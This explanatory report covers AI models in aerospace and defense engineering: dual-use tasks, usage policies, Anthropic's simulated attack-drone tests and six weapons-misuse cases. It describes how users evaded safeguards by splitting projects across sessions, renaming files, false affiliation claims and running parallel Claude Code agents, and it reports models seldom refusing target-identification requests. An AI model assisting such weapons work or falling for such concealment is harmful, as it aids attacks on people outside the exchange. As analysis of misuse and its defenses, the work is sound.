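# AI Models in Aerospace and Defense Engineering: Usage Policies, Refusals, Government Contracts and Verified Access

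## The engineering work in question and why it is hard to sort

General AI models are large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that answer questions, draft documents and write software in almost any field. Engineers use them to help build satellites, launch vehicles, aircraft, air defenses and counter-drone systems (equipment that detects, tracks, identifies or defeats drones). The companies that sell the models forbid some uses, including much weapons development. They train the models to decline such requests and run filters to block them. Much permitted aerospace work closely resembles forbidden work, because civilian spacecraft and missiles often use the same mathematics and software.

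### The range of tasks

Much of an aerospace engineer's week is paperwork. Software on a certified aircraft has to meet a standard called DO-178C, under which engineers write down each requirement, link every test to the requirement it checks and record every change. Documentation often takes 60–80% of total development effort, according to *The transformative impact of generative AI on business workflows*, which Amazon Web Services wrote with two engineers from the rocket company Blue Origin.

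The next stage is analysis. Structural engineers calculate whether a wing spar or a satellite panel will survive its loads. Thermal engineers calculate whether a battery will stay within its temperature limits as a satellite passes in and out of the Earth's shadow. Flight-software engineers write the code that runs the vehicle. Simulation engineers build a virtual copy of the vehicle and fly it thousands of times before the real one flies. Orbit planners choose when to fire a thruster, and for how long, to reach an orbit or avoid debris.

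Sensing work is closer to military use. Radar engineers separate faint echoes from noise and combine them into tracks of moving objects. Counter-drone engineers do the same for small, slow targets and have to tell quadcopters from birds. The resulting track can help an airport halt takeoffs or an army aim a gun.

At the far end are weapon guidance, which steers a munition to its target, and fire control, which aims and times a shot. Even these belong to a wider discipline, guidance, navigation and control (GNC), which covers the software and hardware that work out where a vehicle is, where it should go and how to steer it there. Every launch vehicle and every drone with an autopilot uses some form of GNC. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) includes an interview with an early-career GNC engineer who mostly programmed simulations of orbital rockets, and an engineer in the same job at a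 missile company would describe the work in almost the same way.

### How engineers use models now

The simplest form is the chat assistant. The engineer types a question, reads the answer and copies anything useful into other tools. A coding agent does more of the work itself. It reads the project's files, writes and runs code, checks the results and revises, sometimes for hours.

The best-documented aerospace case comes from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 meters on December 8, 2025, and 246 meters on December 10, along routes that Claude had planned. Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints by hand, because the signal delay rules out steering in real time. For these two drives, the model analyzed orbital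 images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers worked through Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and first supplied it with data and experience from years of driving. The agent built the path from ten-meter segments, critiqued and revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

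JPL then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. The engineers made only minor changes, including one at a narrow corridor where ground-level photographs that the model did not have showed the sand ripples more clearly. They estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. The drives are on record, but the estimate is a projection from two drives, published by the company that sells the model.

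Blue Origin uses AI for engineering documentation. Its engineers check draft requirements with one AI tool before the formal review, when mistakes are still easy to fix, and use another to generate test plans from the approved requirements. AWS credits generative AI with cutting the documentation burden by 40–60%, but it sells the platform and doesn't explain how it calculated the figure, so the figure is weaker evidence than the workflow itself.

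AI use has since spread to hardware design. In 2026, MIT undergraduates had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI copilots, and the winning team's engine ran. Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's gas turbine laboratory, concluded in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) that AI sped up the engineering substantially, that engineering judgment still decided the outcome, and that manufacturing was the slowest step. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (November 2026) presents ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex as tools for mechanical drawings, circuit boards and simulation.

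Defense contractors use the same products. In February 2026, two instructors from the contractor Parsons taught an evening class on building space-system components with ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot. According to the course description, GSAW's *Vibe Coding for Space Systems*, they would show how they were using the method "on real DoD space programs".

Adoption is not universal. The young GNC engineer interviewed in 2025 used AI "very, very infrequently", though coding agents have improved a lot since. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for Aerospace* (2026), a British industry paper, describes adoption across civil aerospace as uneven and attributes much of the caution to concerns about trust.

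Engineers are even more cautious about building a language model into the vehicle than about using one at their desks. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 52 drone developers in 15 countries about building language models into their systems, for tasks ranging from interpreting commands in everyday language to generating flight-control code. About 40% had tried, but only 19% of teams had deployed anything, which seems to mean four of the 21 that tried. The most common reason for not trying was that existing technology already did the job. Certification is another obstacle. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) points out that the European regulator's process for machine-learning components assumes that the developer controls the model's training, which is not true of a company that rents a model from someone else.

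### Dual-use in two examples

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines dual-use technologies as those that can serve both peaceful and military aims or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ends. Its examples include cryptography and nuclear technology. In rocketry, even the introductory equations have both peaceful and military uses.

A rocket accelerates by throwing mass backward. Each bit of propellant that leaves pushes the rest of the vehicle forward, and the same push has more effect as the vehicle gets lighter. Adding up those pushes over a whole burn gives the rocket equation:

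change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the exhaust leaves at 3,000 meters per second and propellant makes up three-quarters of the starting mass, the rocket starts out four times as heavy as it finishes. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, so the rocket gains about 4,160 meters per second, ignoring gravity and air resistance. Doubling the mass ratio to 8 raises the gain only to about 6,240, which is why launch vehicles drop their empty stages on the way up.

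The payload enters this calculation only as a number of kilograms, counted in both the starting and the final mass. The equation is the same whether those kilograms are a satellite or a warhead. Both the Soviet R-7, which launched Sputnik in 1957, and the Atlas that put John Glenn into orbit in 1962 began as intercontinental missiles. A model that refused to work the equation would protect nobody, since any library has it. The harder cases come later in the engineering, where civilian and military work overlap just as much but fewer people have the expertise.

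State estimation is a good example of work that is hard to sort, because survey drones, airliners and guided weapons all need it. It combines noisy sensor readings into a best guess of where a vehicle is and how it is moving. A motion sensor reports many times a second, but its small errors add up and the calculated position drifts. Satellite navigation does not drift in that way, but it reports less often and can drop out. A barometer gives a rough height. The standard method, the Kalman filter, predicts the vehicle's position from the last estimate, then corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error.

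Anthropic used a problem of this kind to measure what its models could contribute to weapons. One test in its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) required a model to write software that would fly a simulated quadcopter through waypoints using a motion sensor, a magnetometer, a barometer, a slow camera and a GPS signal that might fail or give false readings. Such software has military uses because jamming GPS is a common defense against drones. But a delivery company whose drones fly between tall buildings, where satellite signals drop out and bounce off walls, needs much of the same code. So does a planetary rover, which has no GPS. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, names perception, localization, and planning and control as the pillars of driving on another planet, and the same list could outline the drone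 software in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic built new filters against weapons work after finding misuse on its platform. It concedes that the filters "will be imperfect" because the engineering is dual-use.

### What one request reveals

A model rarely has all four of the facts that could distinguish a satellite project from a weapons project: what the object is, what the requested piece does, who the user is, and what the end use will be.

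The function is usually the easiest to identify, since the request has to describe it. But it shows whether the work is harmful only in extreme cases, such as a harmless traceability table for an airliner's software or a dangerous mechanism for detonating a warhead. Code that keeps a moving object centered in a camera frame falls between these extremes, because it could be used to film a cyclist, dock a spacecraft or steer a munition.

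Requests for engineering help often don't say what is being built. An engineer whose Kalman filter has stopped converging asks about matrices and noise settings, and has no reason to mention the vehicle. A coding agent has more to go on, because file names, comments and test data may make clear whether the project is a crop-survey drone or a missile. But the agent's work breaks down into many small steps that each look harmless, and a user who wants to hide the project's purpose can rename the files.

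The model generally has only the user's word for who they are, and anyone can type "I work for a space agency." Honest defense engineers are at a particular disadvantage because secrecy rules may stop them from naming the program that would explain their question.

The end use is the hardest to determine, because it lies in the future and the engineer may not know it either. Space Daily's *At a 140,000-square-foot plant in Long Beach* (2026) describes a factory where Voyager Technologies uses AI agents to speed up the design of circuit boards for both spacecraft and defense systems. Someone asking for help with the layout of one of these boards could truthfully describe it as spacecraft work or defense work.

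Wybitul (2025) states the general problem in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*: the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why, and safety systems lack access to that context. Export-control officials ask similar questions about goods and buyers, but they can consult license applications and end-user statements, while a model may have only one paragraph of text.

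### The two errors and who bears them

With so little information, a model or filter will make two kinds of mistake. It can help a weapons program when the company's policy forbids it, or it can wrongly refuse work that the policy allows.

Both definitions depend on the policy because weapons work is allowed in some settings. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed modeling and simulation, as well as operational planning, among the uses of Claude at the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War since September 2025). A request that breaks the rules on an ordinary account may be permitted under a government contract.

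The first error mainly harms the people the weapon is used against. They take no part in the exchange between user and model and have nobody to complain to. The company may face lawsuits or bad press, but only if someone discovers what happened, which can take months.

Wrongful refusals waste engineers' time and their employers' money. Each loss is small, and the AI developer can easily miss it because a frustrated customer may just switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The refusal then also ends whatever monitoring there was. Wrongful refusals affect the public too, for instance when an airport waits longer for a working drone detector. A deflection, which avoids the question without saying no, can do more damage than an open refusal because the engineer may mistake a vague reply for the best the model can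 do and build on it.

The argument for strict filters is that one effective weapon can do more harm than a very large number of refusals that delay legitimate engineers. This argument is strong when the model would supply expertise that the requester could not easily get elsewhere, but weak for textbook material, because refusing it burdens legitimate users and barely slows malicious ones. Without better information about the object, the user or the purpose, tightening a filter mostly reduces harmful answers by increasing mistaken refusals. Wybitul's proposal to reserve dual-use answers for verified users is meant to provide some of that information, but it remains a high-level design that has not been trialed.

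### The layers between question and answer

No single rule or filter decides what an engineer gets. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company describes its own defenses as a combination of model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Contracts and laws add to what a developer builds. For an aerospace or defense engineer, the layers that matter are these:

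- the usage policy, the public rules a company sets for what its models may be used for
- the model's training, which shapes what the model itself declines
- classifiers, separate automated filters that score requests or answers and can block them
- account monitoring, which can lead to a warning or a ban after the answer has gone out
- government contracts, some of which change the public rules for one customer
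- export-control and security-clearance rules, which limit what an engineer may share with a model in the first place
- verified access, which loosens the filters for users whose identity, employer and purpose the company has checked

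## How far current models help with weapons, and the misuse found so far

Whether strict filters justify the burden they place on legitimate engineers depends partly on how much models can help with weapons projects and who tries to use them for that. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in which models wrote flight software for simulated attack drones, along with a report on customers who had used Claude for weapons work.

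### Drone software in simulation

In the tests, Anthropic gave each model the job of a flight-software engineer. The model received a written brief, a workspace for writing code and a simulated quadcopter subject to wind and sensor noise. It wrote the software, launched the drone and received the data an engineer would collect from a test flight, including the flight path, sensor logs and camera frames. Then it revised the code and flew again until its launches ran out, usually after 12. It had no internet access and no human partner. The score depended only on measured outcomes in the simulator, such as how close the drone came to its target.

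The study covered five models: four of Anthropic's own (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5) and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

One test required the drone to hit a vehicle on a road, in nine settings that varied the vehicle's movement, visibility and surroundings. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in every setting, or 540 launches in all. In another test, the drone had to find a target and release a simulated payload over it. A flight succeeded if the typical miss was under five meters, which Anthropic took as the approximate lethal radius of a grenade.

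| Model | Vehicle strike: parked, easy to see | Vehicle strike: moving at road speed | Vehicle strike: all nine settings | Payload: still target | Payload: moving target | Payload: weaving target, gusty wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | nearly all | 76% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 92% | 77% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | nearly all | 69% | 7% |
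| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 83% | 53% | almost none |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 92% | few | almost none |

The strike rates fell steeply as the conditions became more realistic. Poles, trees and low buildings along the road cut Opus 5's rate against a moving vehicle from 47% to 30%. When the vehicle was a drab color, only Opus 5 ever hit it, on 8% of launches. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys.

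Each setting had only five trials, and the launches within a trial built on the same code, so small differences, such as the one between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, could easily be chance. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is much too wide to be chance. The strike score also counts early launches, when the software was unfinished, so it probably understates how well the final versions flew.

Dropping a payload was easier. Most models could do it reliably over a still target, and four of the five succeeded on more than half their flights when the target moved at about three meters per second, a jogging pace. When the target was a camouflaged car zigzagging among obstacles, Mythos Preview succeeded on 53% of flights and Opus 5 on 44%, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded.

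The remaining test was the navigation problem with an unreliable GPS signal. With clean GPS, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route and typically stopped within a meter or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, as it would under jamming, Opus 5 brought about a third of its flights to within five meters, and the two Mythos models typically ended just under 30 meters away. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 missed by well over 100 meters. Every model failed nearly every attempt when a false signal drifted slowly, and none succeeded at the hardest setting.

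Anthropic regards the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling", because a motivated person would have web access, existing code and the chance to correct the model's mistakes. That is a fair point, especially about the weaker models. But the simulator also made some things easier, because its scenery was much simpler than real terrain and, in the strike test, it marked the target for the model at the start of each flight.

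### From the simulator to a real drone

Anthropic accepts that nothing can replace hardware testing for equipment that has to work on a battlefield, but it gives two reasons to take the simulations seriously. Its investigators had already found people using models for this kind of work, so the simulations were not needed to prove that the threat was real. The simulations also separate strong models from weak ones, which makes them useful for tracking progress.

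Experiments with real drones have had mixed results. *Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, tested models on the surveillance task of finding a particular person in an office and following them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on practical tasks, divided the task into five parts and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on simulated versions. For comparison, its staff wrote their own solutions with the help of coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's solutions on every part except building a map of the office from video.

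In the real flight, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the staff's software did, but because of that weakness, errors in its map threw off its navigation, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Its results also varied. Over ten simulated runs, its best run reached the staff's standard on four of the five parts, while its average run reached it on only three. In a weapon or a delivery drone, that inconsistency would matter more than the best run. The drones also flew slowly, on a single office floor.

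In an earlier civilian project, *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had a model write all the code for a drone command and control station with minimal human input, then demonstrated the station on a real drone in flight. Burke's success is compatible with the low strike rates because relaying commands is easier than steering a drone through the last seconds before an impact. On Holder's DroneBench, a separate set of four drone-control problems, recent models succeed more than half the time.

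In all of Anthropic's weapons tests, the model wrote the software beforehand, and the software flew the drone. Putting the model itself in charge of a mission is harder. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that today's drones cannot yet consistently carry out missions on complex battlefields without human control. The most capable models would probably need computing power outside the drone, reached over a link that an enemy can jam. A model that only writes the code avoids that problem because its work is finished before takeoff.

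Models may also comply with requests to do part of a weapon's work, such as identifying targets. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that no classifier blocked any of its requests to identify targets in images and that the models seldom refused. Vals AI did not establish how effective the models would be in a deployed weapon.

### Six cases on Anthropic's platform

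Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases involving conventional weapons that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The users worked with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no weapons misuse of Fable or Mythos.

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which travels at more than five times the speed of sound. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

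Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into use.

Anthropic does not name the group. El Deeb (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* that the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, control the area. The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, says it is clear from the context that Anthropic means the Houthis. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told the AP that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think the movement would rely on open sources to develop weapons. He has an interest in denying involvement, but the published evidence shows only where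 the users were and what they worked on, and does not establish who directed them.

One user developing a system to intercept torpedoes had Claude help draft a fire control specification, parts of the software, a test plan and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Claude reviewed each draft of the proposal in the role of a hostile expert, and the user revised the text to address its criticisms. The user claimed to work for an equipment manufacturer in the US defense sector. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer hoping to supply the Chinese navy, but it could not identify the company.

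A small freelance team in Russia set out to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and order detonations without human approval. The team trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine and repeatedly used a location in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target. It tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic found ties to a regional Russian university but does not consider the team a state body. It could not verify the team's claim that it had government funding.

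A defense researcher built an electronic warfare suite of about 16 software modules for jamming radar and communications and for suppressing air defenses. The suite estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked targets and planned jamming flights over several days. Partway through the suite's 12 versions, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Account data and content flagged by Anthropic's safeguards linked the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences.

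A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft purchasing documents. The goods included German-made magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar-cell wafers, and aircrew oxygen systems. In briefings for the bureau's director, the user described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Some orders listed Russian government and defense customers, but Anthropic could not confirm who the others were for.

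**Intelligence on microwave weapons, China.** A user who claimed to lead a three-person defense publication team collected public information about foreign high-power microwave weapons, including one designed to stop drone swarms. Over dozens of sessions, the user tried to identify a particular component and its supplier. Anthropic believes the purpose was to copy the weapon and find ways to counter it.

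Anthropic found the four development projects through its own investigations into suspected weapons work. It says it detected the purchasing and intelligence cases but does not explain how. In all six cases, it banned the accounts it linked to the activity and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, which now include new classifiers for weapons development. It also shared information about some of the cases with governments and other companies.

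Two cases from other chapters of the same report also involve military technology. A Russian espionage group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. A user linked to Iran used public data to compile handbooks on the positions of US naval forces. Aerospace and defense companies may therefore be victims of AI misuse, and may also find it in their own engineers' accounts.

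### What the work looked like in a session

Much of this activity would have looked familiar to a civilian engineer. The Yemeni group wrote position-estimation and control software, tuned it and ran flight simulations, as a small launch company would. The torpedo project needed requirements, test plans and a long proposal, similar to the documentation work Blue Origin does with AI. Even the hostile reviewer resembles ordinary practice, since companies bidding for large contracts often ask colleagues to criticize a draft harshly before the customer sees it.

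The purchasing case involved almost no engineering. Requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches are routine office work, and Anthropic acknowledges that each request looked mundane on its own. The destination of the goods was suspicious, and it appeared in the briefings to the director.

In the other cases too, the military purpose was clearer from the context than from the mathematics. A radar coverage calculation could be part of an air-traffic study, but a list of Taiwanese air bases ranked for attack is clearly military. The Russian team's drone code resembled other robotics code in many places, but it also contained a target class for people and coordinates near the front line. These clues were in data, scenarios and settings, and the users made them harder to connect by spreading their projects over many sessions and disguising the software's purpose.

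Investigators who can connect sessions and accounts are more likely to see the whole project, but they often see it late. The electronic warfare suite had reached its twelfth version under Anthropic's monitoring. The drone team began work in mid-May 2026, so it may have continued for weeks or months before Anthropic stopped it.

Linking accounts can also flag ordinary work. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the drone team had done only normal freelance jobs. Banning them is easy to defend when the same people are building an attack drone, but the same method would be much less fair to an innocent contractor who shared an office network or a client with a suspect. Anthropic's published cases do not show how often its investigators suspect the wrong people or how many weapons projects they miss.

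Outsiders cannot easily check the cases because Anthropic holds the conversations and account records. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, but it also disclosed embarrassing failures, including the requests its safeguards let through. That makes its basic description of events more credible than if it had reported only successes. Its judgments about who was behind an account deserve more caution.

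The detailed public evidence on conventional weapons comes mainly from Anthropic, so there is also little basis for estimating how much similar work people do with other models, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, noted of Anthropic's earlier findings on cyberattacks that the company can see misuse only of its own models, and that careful attackers may choose open-source models or another provider to avoid being watched. Project Pilot gives no reason to think the underlying abilities are unique to Claude, since newer models from all three developers improved on its drone tasks.

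### How much the models added

The main dispute is over uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with AI than without it. Neither the simulations nor the misuse cases measure uplift directly. Measuring it properly would require comparing similar teams working on the same project with and without a model, which would be hard to do responsibly for weapons development.

The argument that AI models greatly help weapons developers starts from a shortage of engineers. *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that groups without state backing have long lacked people trained in advanced weapons software. In its account, the Yemeni group used a commercial coding agent to replace an engineering team. The paper treats the Russian drone team as a second example and a possible sign of a wider pattern.

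There is good evidence that models can replace human programmers. Anthropic's tests show that recent models can write working flight code alone, and the Yemeni group divided its programming among several copies of Claude. The evidence that models lead to better weapons is much weaker. GNET describes the group as using the agent to improve the range and precision of ballistic missiles, but the only reported field test was of a smaller guided rocket, and it apparently failed. Anthropic selected the two cases because they were notable, so they cannot establish how widespread the practice is.

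Anthropic reports that the people in the four development cases already had access to the weapons hardware they were working with and expertise in it, which limits what the cases can show about beginners. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) is more informative about them. The writer spent months trying to build an attack drone by following a chatbot's instructions and concluded that the model "couldn't teach a rube like me to build a backyard shack". One writer's experience is weak evidence about what a more skilled amateur could do, but it illustrates how much of the work is not coding.

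A missile program needs propellant, airframes, electronics and a test site, and a language model supplies none of these. Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. It says models are likely to help small groups that lack expertise, and governments that have resources but too few engineers or analysts. The cases fit the second description at least as well as the first, since several of the users were experienced and appear to have wanted to work faster.

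Drones need much less manufacturing than ballistic missiles because a builder can buy most of the hardware. Software is therefore a larger share of the work of turning a hobby drone into a weapon, and a model that writes good software removes more of the difficulty. So models probably give the most help to people who already have drones and some technical skill but cannot hire enough programmers. Models could still help with missiles despite the failed rocket, because failure is normal in rocket development. If a model can find the cause of a failed launch in hours, it could shorten the wait before the next attempt, even without making any single rocket better.

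### What open-weight models offer

A company can refuse a request or ban an account only on a service it controls. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after any ban, so the value of restrictions on Claude or ChatGPT depends on how much worse the freely available alternatives are.

In Anthropic's drone tests, the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 varied greatly with the task. If a user lost access to Opus 5 and switched to Kimi K3, the simulated hit rate on a moving vehicle would fall from 47% to 1.6%. The rate for dropping a payload on a slowly moving target would fall only from 76% to 53%, and the difference was smaller still for a stationary target. Restrictions on the best models therefore hinder harder drone work much more than easier work.

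The pattern was similar in companion tests of how well models could find people, often the step before an attack. When models tried to identify where outdoor photographs were taken, Kimi K3's typical error was 385 kilometers, about the same as Sonnet 5's but ten times Mythos Preview's 37 kilometers. When they tried to work out users' home locations from a week of social media posts, Kimi K3's typical error was 26 kilometers and Mythos Preview's was 20.

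Anthropic sells closed models and favors limits on China's access to advanced chips, so a warning about Chinese open-weight models suits its interests. But the same results show that Anthropic's own models would be more useful to a drone builder than Moonshot's Kimi. The results date from September, and by November Moonshot had a newer version, Kimi K3.1, so the gap may already have narrowed.

Some of the people in the misuse cases already had alternatives to Claude before Anthropic banned them. The Chinese electronic warfare researcher was running a self-hosted model alongside Claude and had connected it to the targeting software. The Yemeni group had built an offline simulation toolkit that needed neither Claude nor standard engineering software. Anthropic could stop Claude from helping them further, but it could not take back the code they already had.

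## What the published usage policies forbid and allow

Anthropic banned the accounts in those six cases under its usage policy, which applies to both a rocket group in Yemen and an engineer at a satellite company in Colorado. OpenAI has a similar policy, and both companies forbid the development of weapons, including conventional ones. The policies differ in how much detail they give about the software and parts that go into a weapon, and in whether customers need permission for military work that doesn't involve weapons. Several other developers have looser rules, and some open-weight models have no usage rules.

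### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026. It covers anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people who use it through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's product. It therefore applies to a contractor who uses Claude inside a third-party design tool. Users are also responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems.

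The weapons section of Anthropic's policy contains six prohibitions. Customers may not develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons, "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", or other systems designed to deliver lethal or destructive force. They may not develop or operate software or components for testing or operating weapons, such as those for targeting, fire control and engagement (attacking a target). They may not arm drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms, or develop weapons delivery systems. They also may not buy, sell or transfer weapons illegally, or get around licensing and export controls to do so. The last two prohibitions deal mainly with CBRN weapons, though one also covers explosive devices.

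For engineers at defense companies, "weapons functionalities" may be the most important phrase. It suggests a distinction between the parts of a military system used to fight and the parts that aren't, such as the cabin-pressure controls of a fighter aircraft. An engineer could reasonably read the rule as not covering work on those controls, but Anthropic doesn't define the phrase, and the same sentence also forbids work on "weapons" without qualification. The distinction would help little with a missile, where nearly every part serves the attack.

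Anthropic also states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", as long as the use complies with them. Working for an arms manufacturer is therefore not a violation, and an employee of a missile company may use Claude to fix the payroll system. A hobbyist with no military connection still may not use it to arm a drone. Rijo (2026), who compared this version with its predecessor in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the policy paragraph containing this statement is new.

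Some military work falls under Anthropic's surveillance rule instead. The rule forbids customers to target or track people or their property without consent, and its examples include battlefield management, facial recognition and predictive policing. Battlefield management usually refers to software that shows commanders where friendly and hostile forces are and helps them assign units to tasks. Because the policy lists it as an example of targeting or tracking without consent, it is hard to judge how much of this software the rule covers. A live map of enemy vehicles plainly tracks other people's property without their consent. A program that schedules fuel deliveries for an army's own trucks could loosely count as battlefield management, but it doesn't target or track anyone without consent.

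### Rules for hardware that Claude controls

The November policy introduced controls for machines that act on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. The controls apply to vehicles, aircraft, drones and mobile robots that move through airspace or near people. They also apply to machinery that could strike or crush someone, and to equipment with dangerous levels of pressure, voltage or laser power.

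A qualified person must be able to watch such equipment and stop it at any time. If that person intervenes, or if the connection to Anthropic's services drops, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. The equipment, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce limits on speed, force, operating area and similar quantities so that a bad command from the model can't override them.

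Most desk engineering is exempt from the extra controls, because Anthropic excludes plans, code, waypoints and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment executes them. By that standard, the Perseverance drives would have been exempt, since JPL's engineers checked the route before sending it to Mars. A company that let Claude steer its test drones directly would need an autopilot with its own speed and area limits and a safe response to a lost link. Many commercial autopilots already have these features, so the burden on a careful operator looks modest.

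Meeting the hardware rules doesn't make a forbidden project acceptable. Anthropic repeats in the same section that its policy prohibits actions related to weapons, so an armed drone would still be forbidden even if a human supervisor had a stop button. The rules also don't replace aviation law or certification.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as critical infrastructure, national security and "product safety components", which could include parts of an aircraft. OpenAI does not specify a stop control, a response to a lost connection or independent limits, which leaves more of the engineering to the customer.

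### Suspicion, blocks and appeals

Under the September 2025 policy, Anthropic could restrict an account if it learned of a violation. Rijo points out that it now only needs to suspect one. Its possible responses have grown to include warnings and partial limits as well as suspension and termination. Anthropic's 2023 policy had also provided for warnings.

Anthropic now adds that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which helps an engineer whose harmless question about a control loop sets off a filter. But the lower threshold for enforcement puts the same engineer at greater risk, because an account full of flight-control code and unexplained acronyms could look suspicious. Anthropic has a reason to act early, since the electronic warfare researcher reached a twelfth version before losing access.

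Anthropic's usage policy doesn't include a way to appeal enforcement decisions. The email address and feedback button Anthropic provides are for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. Under OpenAI's policy, customers can appeal if they think the company has made an enforcement mistake.

Anthropic reserves the right to change the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. It also mentions programs that adjust the safeguards for approved users. It names two, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but none for aerospace or defense engineering.

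### How Anthropic's weapons clause grew

Anthropic has published five versions of its usage policy since 2023, and the weapons clause has grown from one line to a section. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) did not allow customers to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", explosives or other systems designed to harm people. The line appeared in a list of illegal and highly regulated goods and services.

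Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, changed the verbs in the weapons clause to produce, modify, design, market and distribute, and dropped "utilize". Read literally, the clause now covered making and selling a weapon but not using one, although a separate ban on facilitating violence would have covered many attacks. The 2024 policy also introduced the clause on government contracts, whose wording has not changed since.

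The next major revision came in September 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company terms, keeps a copy of the clause in its *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). The clause still referred to systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life. Compared with the June 2024 version, it added bans on designing "weaponization and delivery processes", on circumventing regulatory controls to acquire weapons, and on developing high-yield explosives or CBRN weapons.

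Anthropic's announcement, *Usage policy update* (2025), does not mention these additions to the weapons clause. It summarizes "some of the changes", covering cybersecurity, political content, law enforcement and consumer-facing advice. It describes the rewritten law-enforcement rules as a clarification that does not change which uses are permitted or prohibited.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announces the current version, says that most of the changes clarify existing rules and that the new text draws on misuse the company had seen in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations. According to InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary of the announcement, the policy now states explicitly that the weapons ban covers the software and components that make a weapon work, as well as arming drones.

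Clarification is a fair word for part of this. Writing the guidance code for a missile was hard to separate from designing the missile in 2024 too, and naming the software mainly removes an excuse. Other edits change more than the clarity of the text:

- The 2024 clause did not mention testing or operating a weapon. The current one covers both, so an engineer who writes software for a firing range now has a specific rule to worry about.
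- Anthropic replaced the reference to harming human life with "lethal or destructive force". A device built only to wreck equipment fits the new words more easily than the old.
- The 2024 clause forbade marketing or distributing any weapon. The current section forbids only illegal sales and transfers, which is a loosening. A licensed manufacturer's brochure for a lawful product no longer falls under its plain wording.

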